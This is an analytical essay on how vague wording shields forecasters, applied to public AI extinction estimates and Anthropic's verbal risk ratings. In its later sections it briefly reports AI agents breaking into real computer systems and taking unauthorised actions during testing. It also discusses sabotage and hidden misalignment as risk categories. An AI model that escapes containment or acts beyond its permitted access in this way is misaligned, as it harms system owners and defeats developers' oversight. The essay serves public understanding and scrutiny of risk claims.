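In the stock market experiments, a wrong forecast counted as equally bad in either direction. Real audiences often punish one kind of mistake more than the other, and which kind they punish more can change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused American intelligence agencies of failing to piece together the warning signs. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, critics accused them of drawing conclusions the evidence didn't support. Tetlock and Mellers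 (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this back-and-forth "accountability ping-pong". An agency punished for a missed warning starts warning more readily, gets a reputation for false alarms, and then requires stronger evidence before it warns, until it misses something again.

They explain the trap with signal detection theory, which separates a forecaster's skill from her readiness to raise the alarm. Suppose forecasters must judge which of 200 foreign governments are about to collapse, and 100 of them are. The evidence looks worse on average for those 100, but the two groups overlap a lot. The figures below are invented. They assume that the evidence for each group follows a bell curve, with the centres one standard deviation apart for the first two forecasters and two apart for the third.

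| Forecaster | Collapses foreseen | Collapses missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to warn | 84 | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Slow to warn | 50 | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| More skilled | 84 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The first two forecasters are equally skilled and make the same number of mistakes. Bullying the one who is slow to warn after she misses a collapse will make her quick to warn, which doesn't help anyone who cares about both missed events and false alarms. Only better evidence or better judgment can produce the results in the third row, and an agency can't tell whether it is getting closer to them unless it records its forecasts and checks them against what happened.

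The same approach shows when a speaker who fears blame will sound the alarm. Let $M$ be the blame for missing a disaster, $F$ the blame for a false alarm and $p$ the probability of the disaster. Silence has an expected cost of $pM$ and a warning has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, so she should warn when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss brings ten times as much blame as a false alarm, she should warn at anything above about 9 percent. If a false alarm brings three times as much blame as a miss, she should wait until she is 75 percent sure. She might say "there is a serious danger" in both situations, and her listeners couldn't tell whether she meant 9 percent or 75, because her choice to use the phrase depends on both how likely she thinks the danger is and which mistake she fears being blamed for.

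A warning without a deadline can hardly ever become a false alarm, so $F$ is close to zero and so is the threshold. The speaker can therefore warn about nearly everything with little risk to their reputation. The word "unlikely" seems to give less protection to people who reassure the public. Unlikely things do sometimes happen, but the volcano experiment suggests that audiences still tend to blame the speaker when they do.

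Tetlock and Mellers want to separate analysts' probability estimates from judgments about which mistake is worse. They would score analysts for accuracy, treating misses and false alarms alike, and leave elected officials to decide which to fear more. A vice president who can't tolerate even a 1 percent chance of a terrorist bomb could then argue in public for acting on 1 percent, but he couldn't pressure the analysts to raise their estimate to 30 percent. Tetlock and Mellers expect politicians to dislike this arrangement because vague estimates let them avoid a difficult choice. Under the new system, they would have to accept either an unlimited number of false alarms or some chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city, and few would want to be on record as accepting the latter.

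### Looking well informed

A forecaster may be tempted to say something she doesn't believe even if her audience punishes both mistakes equally. Economists model this by assuming that the audience can't see how good her information is and must judge it by whether her forecasts come true.

Say that one bank in ten like this one fails in a given year. An analyst has a source who is right 80 percent of the time, whether the bank is sound or failing, and the source says it is failing. By Bayes' rule the chance of failure is now

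$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

Her information triples her estimate of the risk, which any client would want to know. But if clients will remember only whether she was right, she does best to say that the bank will survive, because there is a 69 percent chance that it will. Every analyst with the same source has the same incentive, so the clients hear unanimous reassurance from people who privately think the danger is three times the normal level.

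A different reward can push her the other way. If fifty rivals have already said that the bank is safe, agreeing with them earns her a fiftieth of the credit if they are right. Predicting a collapse gives her a 31 percent chance of being the only one who saw it coming. If fame goes to whoever made the most striking correct prediction, she may do best to announce that the bank will collapse. This might partly explain why Tetlock's most quoted experts were also among the most overconfident.

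A vague phrase is an attractive compromise for a forecaster who thinks a bank has a 31 percent chance of collapsing. If she says "I have serious concerns about this bank," she passes on some of the bad news and can take credit if the bank collapses, without having committed herself to predicting it. Scoring her by her average Brier score over many forecasts would remove the temptation, because she would do best by saying 31 percent. A prize for the single best score would bring some of it back, because she would have to stand out from equally well-informed forecasters to win.

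### Judging the method instead of the result

An employer could try to avoid these problems by judging forecasters on how they reason instead of on their results. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. For a single forecast, the case for it looks strong, because people who know an outcome exaggerate how foreseeable it was and judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the reasoning was sound. If a volcanologist checked the records and estimated a 20 percent chance that lava would reach a town, she did nothing wrong even if it did, and a reviewer looking at her method would see that.

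American intelligence agencies already had guidelines for good analysis in 2011, and managers rated analysts on how well they followed them. Tetlock and Mellers thought this might work but noted that the agencies had never checked. There was also no evidence that the agencies' compulsory training in structured techniques, which was meant to reduce bias, had the benefits its designers claimed. Managers may give higher ratings to analysts they agree with. To test the ratings, an agency would have to compare them with the accuracy of the analysts' later forecasts. It can't do that if the forecasts are too vague to score, so vague wording can protect a bad method as well as a careful analyst.

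They also admit that an agency would take a risk by going first. It would publish its own mistakes, it might lose to any critics it invited to compete, and its scores might look poor next to those of a prediction market, where people bet on events. They still recommend going first, but they understand why a prudent director would refuse. By staying vague, an agency avoids having a record at all. This is a better argument that vagueness protects a forecaster than the fear that readers punish numerical forecasts, because it doesn't depend on how readers react to one bad forecast.

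### Warnings that stay open for years

Participants in these experiments read about one invented event and learned within minutes how it had ended, and the forecaster had no chance to explain what he had meant. The experiments mainly tested "unlikely" and "likely", along with a few related words such as "doubtful". None used "serious risk" or "non-trivial", which speakers tend to apply to dangers whose outcome may not be known for decades. A warning about human extinction is the extreme case, because if it proved right, no one would be left to revise their opinion of the speaker.

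The most relevant results for such warnings are the ratings people gave before they knew the outcome. Across the three experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, wording had no robust effect on credibility at that stage. Dieckmann's dissertation also found no difference. Its 85 participants read terrorism forecasts, some with numbers and some without, and the source's credibility averaged about 5.1 in both cases. Readers found the forecasts with numbers slightly more useful. If this holds outside the laboratory, someone warning of a distant danger would be trusted equally whether they called it "non-trivial" or gave a number.

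But giving a number might not protect the speaker's reputation much either. Dieckmann's participants judged how likely an attack was more by how convincing they found the written evidence than by whether the forecast gave it a 1, 5 or 10 percent chance. Only 39 percent of them rated the attacks in the same order as the stated chances. Those who were less comfortable with numbers relied on the written evidence most. So an expert who describes a disaster vividly and gives it a 1 percent chance may be remembered years later as having predicted it.

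A proper test would have to follow real speakers for years in which the predicted event doesn't happen, while their allies and critics argue about what they meant. The open letter to Bernanke is the closest example so far. Despite its loose wording, reporters called the signatories four years later to ask what they now thought.

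## What public statements about AI risk commit their speakers to

Warnings that AI could end humanity may not be settled for decades, so for now readers can check little besides the wording. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), quoted both posts and wrote that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". That criticism is fair to Coxon, because "could" excludes only impossibility, but less fair to Hubinger, who gave an event, a deadline and a minimum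 probability.

Interviewers often ask leaders of AI companies to put a number on the risk. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the chance of catastrophe "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as nonsense, according to a third-party summary, TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said of human extinction, "It's not zero", in an interview with Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Asked for his p(doom), the informal term for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

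Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, Royle reports. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024).

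Critics' statements are just as varied. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "profound category error", according to AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). The AI critic Gary Marcus titled a 2026 article *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*.

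| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | "Doom", undefined | None | None | Above 0 |
| Ibrahim | Extinction | None | None | Above 0 |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 25% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Three decades | None | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None | "Could" |
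| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None | "Meaningful" |
| MIRI | "Unprecedented catastrophe" | None | Smarter-than-human AI this decade | "Will" |
| LeCun | "Doom", undefined | None | None | Below that of nuclear holocaust |
| Andreessen | AI decides to kill humanity | None | None | Effectively 0 |
| Marcus | AI kills all humans | 2030 | None | "Not going to" |

Only Hinton and Hubinger give an event, a deadline and a probability. Marcus comes close, since most readers would take his flat denial to mean a probability near zero.

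Hubinger wrote in his post that "we" at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans, and that "I personally" put the chance above 10 percent. He attributed the general claim to the company but the number only to himself. tbreak, a technology site, looked for a published Anthropic forecast with the same probability and did not find one. Hubinger later added that he thought the risk from present models was "low" and that he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise when AI systems improve themselves (Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). An accurate quotation of his 10 percent figure therefore has to make clear that it refers to superintelligence and not to present models.

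### A number for an undefined disaster

Amodei did not make clear which event he was giving a 25 percent chance, though the number makes his statement look like the most exact one a company leader has made. In *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, TechRadar took him to mean a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central wrote of "AI dooming us all", although the article's web address describes the 25 percent as a threat of job losses.

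If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed 50 million people, and humanity recovered, the score for Amodei's 25 percent forecast would depend on what "really, really badly" means. His Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.06 if the phrase means extinction and 0.56 if it means a catastrophe on a scale without recent precedent. Someone who wanted to credit or blame him could do either by choosing a definition.

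Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go very badly and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a mixed result. He has also warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. If AI did that and also cured several cancers, the outcome would have to count as very good or very bad, or else he gave it no chance. He was probably speaking loosely on stage and meant neither.

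When a speaker describes an event loosely, readers also can't tell whether he has changed his mind. In 2023 Amodei put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Fortune (2023) reported. In 2025 he gave a higher number for things going really, really badly, which should be less probable because anything that goes really, really badly has also gone wrong. Taken literally, his estimate rose by more than the figures suggest. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his estimate as 10 to 25 percent three months before he gave the higher number, so it is at least as likely that he never held two separate estimates and has always had a rough feeling that the risk is about a fifth.

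The same difficulty affects surveys and more careful speakers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), a page promoting a book about AI extinction, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended academic AI conferences. In it, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The "e.g." includes other outcomes without specifying them. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

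One reply to Benthall is that, according to Axios, some people use "doom" to include the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people survive but no longer control their society. Someone might reasonably think a permanent loss of control is nearly as bad as extinction and want one word for both. But speakers rarely say how much of their number belongs to each outcome. One person's 25 percent might be all extinction, which implies two billion expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Another's might be 2 percent extinction and 23 percent disasters in which hardly anybody dies, which implies about 160 million.

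A very high probability does not make a forecast testable. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.99 percent, but without a deadline, the forecast can never be shown wrong, however long people survive. Hinton's lower forecast commits him to more because he specified extinction within about thirty years. If people are still here then, his Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.04.

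### What "not zero" and "non-trivial" leave open

Ibrahim and Hassabis claim only that the chance is above zero. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same claim in a lecture at Oxford in May, when he spoke of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" (NDTV). All three say almost nothing about how large the chance is. They contradict Andreessen, whose "category error" implies that AI could no more choose to kill us than a toaster could, but not LeCun, because a chance much smaller than that of nuclear holocaust is still above zero.

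"Non-trivial" seems to say more. It has several close relatives, including Christiano's "meaningful risk" and the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage that Amodei described in an essay of January 2026 (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Suppose a speaker says there is a non-trivial chance that AI kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is the probability times eight billion:

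| If "non-trivial" means | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |

The expected death tolls are averages over two very different outcomes. At a risk of 0.1 percent, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that everybody does. A government would still want these figures when deciding how much to spend, and two officials who agree that the risk is "non-trivial" could have figures in mind that differ by a factor of 100.

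The phrase also depends on what decision the listener has in mind. Say a precaution would remove the risk entirely at cost $C$, that society will pay $V$ to save a life, and that $N$ people are alive. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of extinction exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{V \times N}$$

If $V$ is one million dollars, $p^*$ is about one in eight million for a research programme costing a billion dollars, and about one in eight hundred for a halt to AI development costing the world ten trillion dollars. A chance of one in a hundred thousand would therefore be far from trivial for the programme but well below the threshold for the halt. Both thresholds fall if we count people not yet born, as Benthall does when he includes in the largest possible loss everyone who would have lived until the sun burns out.

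The figure also needs a time period, as the chance of nuclear war does. If the risk stays constant, someone who says "10 percent this century" and someone who says "1 percent this decade" hold nearly the same view, though the first figure is ten times as large and will sound more alarming.

Declining to go beyond "not zero" can be reasonable. Ibrahim told Royle, "Anything beyond that is just me guessing", and Hassabis refused to give percentages on the grounds that no one knows. Ibrahim's refusal seems to reflect a general view about forecasting rather than a wish to dodge an awkward question, because she was also cautious about a cheerful forecast. Asked about Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, she said people can't really predict what the future looks like.

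Hinton agrees that the numbers are guesses. He told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", but he gives one anyway. His listeners learn that his gut feeling is nearer 10 percent than 0.1 percent, while Ibrahim's listeners can't tell which is nearer hers. She could have been just as candid about her uncertainty and still given a wide range, such as "somewhere between one in a thousand and one in five, and I don't trust either end". Whether such a guess means anything is a separate dispute.

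Ibrahim has committed herself to more than her interview suggests, because she signed the 2023 statement, as did Hassabis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction is "not zero", but the expected number of deaths would be less than a hundredth of one person, and nobody would give it that priority. We can't tell from her signature what her estimate is, but we can tell that "not zero" understates it.

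### Conditions that come and go

Some warnings describe what will happen if nobody acts. Ibrahim told Royle that "if we don't do anything" to reduce the danger, we will end up exactly where we don't want to go. Axios summarised Amodei's January essay as a warning of what will happen without smart, speedy intervention. Readers cannot tell from either condition how much action would be enough.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom), "but the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios, he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. The two claims are consistent. If the chance of catastrophe would be 40 percent without a response, and humanity has a 90 percent chance of responding well enough, the overall chance is 4 percent. If the chance without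 a response would be 80 percent, and humanity has a 95 percent chance of responding well enough, the overall chance is still 4 percent. But Pichai could claim to have been right about almost any future that isn't a catastrophe, since even after a quiet decade he could say that humanity had rallied.

Christiano's warning has a longer chain. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that "if that happens then most people could die" (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). A reader who wants a probability of mass death has to multiply three numbers:

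| Step | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligence without better alignment | 20% | 80% |
| They lose control of it ("I expect") | 70% | 95% |
| Most people die ("could") | 15% | 60% |
| All three | about 2% | about 46% |

The range for "could" covers the middle 80 percent of answers in Kucharski's quiz, and the other figures are invented. Christiano didn't put numbers on the steps, but he usefully separated them. Two people who disagree about the total can find out which step they disagree about.

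MIRI's scientists avoid vague words about probability by saying that the catastrophe "will" happen, which most readers would take as close to certain. But the claim applies only if somebody builds smarter-than-human AI by 2030, and if somebody does, people will argue about whether it is really smarter than a human. The claim also gives no deadline for the catastrophe, so MIRI could defend it for years after the condition had been met.

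Forecasters can also avoid being wrong by covering every possibility. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, gives an outlook for AI progress that ranges from a plateau to rapid acceleration. Almost nothing that happens could prove this outlook wrong, though it may be an honest summary of how little anyone knows, and it is informative to readers who expected only one of those futures. The report commits to much more about the present. According to Axios, it found that today's systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control, a claim other scientists can test now.

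### "Overblown" and other dismissals

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) paraphrases LeCun as thinking that many AI risks are overblown. Calling a risk overblown compares it with what other people believe, so we can't tell what the claim means without knowing whose belief it refers to and how high their estimate was. If the public fears a 30 percent chance of extinction and the real chance is 10 percent, the fear is overblown, but the expected death toll is still 800 million. If the public fears a 1 percent chance and the real chance is 0.1 percent, the fear is overblown by a larger factor, and the expected toll is eight million. "Serious" is vague in a different way, because it leaves the reader to guess a threshold.

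LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is better because it ranks two dangers, but it gives no number for the nuclear one. Someone who put nuclear holocaust at 20 percent this century might call a 1 percent risk from AI "a lot less likely". Bengio, on the other side of the argument, has said that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of extinction, it would not be acceptable (Fortune, 2025). The two men could agree about the probability and differ only about how much risk is acceptable. LeCun also told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all", which suggests a figure well below 1 percent, but people can worry more or less about the same odds.

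According to the headline of Forlini's article, he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, he uses the phrase about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" containment and called the incidents "totally preventable". A reader who sees only the headline will think he gave extinction a probability of zero. Loose quotation can exaggerate a dismissal of risk as well as a warning.

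Andreessen put the probability at zero, so he took a greater risk of being wrong than LeCun did. But his claim covers only AI deciding to kill humanity. Axios lists people using AI to make weapons as one of the two main routes to catastrophe, and that route doesn't require AI to decide anything. Andreessen could therefore be entirely right about the category error, and enormous numbers of people could still die. In the same essay, he asked those who warn of AI extinction what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Those are excellent questions, but his own description of public debate as "hysterical fear and paranoia", published on the website of his firm, a16z, is at least as hard to test.

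Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*, "We are very far away." Without a date, that claim can't be checked. He then said that a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions was clearly a greater worry than an AI doing so. That comparison can be roughly checked, since whichever disaster came first would count for or against him. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", which can't be checked at all.

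Marcus's denial specifies an event and a date, so in January 2031 anybody will be able to check whether he was right. But humanity's survival until then would be only weak evidence for his view over Hubinger's. If Hubinger is right about a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, and the risk is spread evenly, the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 4 percent. Survival would therefore have about a 96 percent chance on Hubinger's figure and nearly 100 percent on Marcus's. Marcus expects superintelligent machines to exist eventually. He and Hubinger might disagree far more about 2050, but neither has offered a forecast for that date.

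Claims about the present can be tested sooner than predictions. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, wouldn't predict the future in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, but he told Hall that the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents". Anthropic at first took a similar view of the cases in which its Claude models got into real systems during tests. After finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Dinaburg's claim was about existing evidence, so others could dispute it within days.

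### A statement about priorities

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement can't be scored as a forecast because it gives no probability or deadline.

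That may be the wrong standard. The sentence is about what governments and companies should do, and a person can believe it whether they put the risk of extinction at 1 percent or 50. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concerns and "open up discussion". The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of making the subject respectable to discuss. A news report reproduced by techyes adds that the drafters kept the sentence short to avoid disagreement among signatories. Members of the CIA's Board of National Estimates also agreed on a phrase that hid their differences, but their job was to tell the president how likely a war was, while the signatories had no such duty to estimate anything.

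The Center for AI Safety's publicity was less careful than the statement. In the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center wrote that scientists had warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This compared the sizes of the two risks, whereas the signatories had compared their priority. A smaller risk that the world has neglected may deserve as much new effort as a larger one on which governments already spend billions. A signatory who thought AI extinction much less likely than nuclear war could therefore sign the statement honestly and still object to the headline.

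A statement of priorities still commits its signatories to something, because others can compare it with what they do. Three years later Coxon said that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first", because its staff believe that no one else will act responsibly (TechSpot). Someone who accepts that reasoning could sign the statement and keep building AI, though anyone who rejects it could fairly ask what the signatories have given up by signing.

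### What the speakers stand to gain

Coxon also made the most direct accusation about motives, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. He worked at both companies, so his account deserves some weight, though he named nobody and quoted nothing. It is consistent with Marks's remark that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Amodei's public figure of 25 percent does not fit it well, because that is higher than the minimum Hubinger gave, even if the event Amodei described is more loosely defined.

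Leaders of AI companies answer to several audiences who want different things. Investors are the most visible, because Axios expects Anthropic to go public at a value of up to two trillion dollars. Some critics say that warnings are a form of advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot. LeCun, who is also critical of these companies, calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus argues that every such warning brings in billions more from venture capitalists, but he doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of products that were improving and selling at the same time. Even if warnings do attract investment, that doesn't show that anyone gave them for that purpose.

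With regulators, an AI company's leader has reasons to avoid both very low and very high estimates of the danger. Axios describes the companies as practically begging for regulation, and critics reply that the rules would favour the firms that already lead the market. A leader who wants rules can't call the danger negligible, but a high number would help people like Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed banning superintelligence altogether. "Real danger" suits a company that wants some regulation but no ban. That is a reason to be suspicious of the phrase, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose it for that purpose.

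How staff and courts would respond to these statements is conjecture. A chief executive who dismissed the danger might lose researchers who joined because they feared it. If an AI system did great harm, the victims' lawyers could quote his 25 percent estimate to show that he knew of the danger, or his reassurances to show that he misled people. "Not zero" would be weaker evidence for either claim. None of these leaders has said publicly that lawyers shape such answers, and Ibrahim's consistency about forecasts is some evidence that her answer has a simpler explanation.

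Researchers depend on peers, funders and policymakers. Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Bengio launched a non-profit with $30 million to build safer AI, and its work matters more if the danger is real. Readers should know about these interests, but it is unclear whether they motivate the warnings, because people who sincerely fear a disaster will also raise money to prevent it. Constantin reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This suggests that money was not his motive, though he did gain an audience of over 100 million people.

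Peer pressure may also affect the numbers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks a community in which one person is "an under 10% guy" and another "an over 10% guy". If a figure marks which group someone belongs to, people may pick one near their friends' and stop thinking about it. This is plausible, but the joke isn't evidence for it, and nobody has measured how much researchers' estimates follow their colleagues'.

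Andreessen divided people who warn about AI risk into "Baptists", who sincerely believe their warnings, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the panic (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Critics of the warnings can be divided the same way. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and LeCun runs an AI company, AMI Labs, so both have money at stake if fear leads governments to restrict AI. Marcus is harder to place, since he thinks the leading AI companies are dangerous for other reasons and wants attention to shift from extinction to harms already happening.

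Dismissing extinction also carries little risk to a critic's reputation. Suppose Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent is exactly right. Then there is a 90 percent chance that humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger looks like an alarmist, and LeCun looks sensible. In the other 10 percent of cases, LeCun was wrong, but his reputation doesn't suffer because nobody survives. A smaller disaster could embarrass a critic only if he had said beforehand which disasters would count against him. LeCun had not, and when the agents broke into Hugging Face, he could attribute it to bad sandboxes.

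## Risk ratings in AI companies' safety documents

People expect less precision from a chief executive speaking on stage than from a company's written risk assessments, which staff draft with care and sometimes send to outside reviewers. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. It has also published two risk reports in 2026, each covering all its models. Both kinds of document are based on the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the dangers the company takes most seriously and the capabilities that call for stronger protection.

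A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a person with a science degree make a known biological weapon. A risk rating is a verbal grade, such as "low", for the danger that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic writes definitions for its thresholds, but it usually gives its risk ratings as a word without a definition, sometimes adding a comparison.

### From "very low" to "low"

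*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave an early rating of this kind as practice for later obligations. It assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low." Evan Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers. His later figure of more than 10 percent concerned superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict the report's rating.

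Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same grade in early 2026. It kept that grade for the more capable Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and for Sonnet 5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). The Opus 5 wording below comes from a quotation in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models of summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
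| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | "Very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" |
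| August 2026 | All models, including Mythos 5 | "Low" |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" |

The comparisons indicate that the risk rose in April, but not by how much. The wording fits a rise from one in a million to either two in a million or one in a thousand.

Anthropic (2026) rated the risk "low" in the summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but "very low" in the body, and on 25 June it corrected the summary to match. Seven weeks later the company deliberately changed its rating from "very low" to "low", and the change made headlines. Readers could not tell from the words alone how far apart the two ratings were. A misprinted percentage would have been just as easy to miss, but a reader who noticed it could have calculated the difference.

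Anthropic published the new rating on 14 August. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents. On 30 July the company had reported three cases in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing.

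Mythos 5 did not change between June, when it was rated "very low", and August, but Anthropic became less confident that it understood its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. On 24 July, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had justified a "very low" rating for that model partly by noting that it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards and was also rated "very low". Three weeks later, the Fable 5 rating used in that comparison was out of date.

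A blogger, thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the August argument as follows: the individual claims support "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" out of caution because it was less certain of them. Some simple arithmetic suggests that this was more than caution. Suppose the argument, if sound, puts the risk at 0.1 percent. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 5 percent. The overall risk is then

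$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

which is nearly six times the figure the argument gives. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong, so doubts about the reasoning belong in the estimate itself.

Verbal ratings can still be inconsistent with one another. Anthropic counts deliberately planted misalignment as a separate risk and rates it "low". As thezvi notes, the total risk must then be at least "low", because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. The pilot report had the same problem. Anthropic (2025) called the overall risk "very low" and then mentioned several threats with "similar but low levels of absolute risk". Perhaps its staff meant "low" in the everyday sense, which includes very low, but the later documents use "low" and "very low" as separate grades.

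The August report also breaks the risk into parts, and thezvi sets out how. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

It then states them in words rather than numbers. It considers a severe hidden misalignment that shows up across many situations "very unlikely", and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated before it does catastrophic harm. One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1 percent chance of occurring and a 70 percent chance of prevention, which leaves a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Another might take them to mean 10 percent and 40 percent, which leaves 6 percent, twenty times as much. thezvi doubts that mitigation is even "somewhat likely", because nobody has had a chance to fix a fault that nobody has detected.

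Even a risk rating given as a percentage would be hard to score. Anthropic describes the danger that a present model does something to "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". If a catastrophe came in 2035, people would still argue about whether a model from 2026 had made it more likely.

### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) about the danger that AI automates research so fast that it upsets the global balance of power. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low", but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

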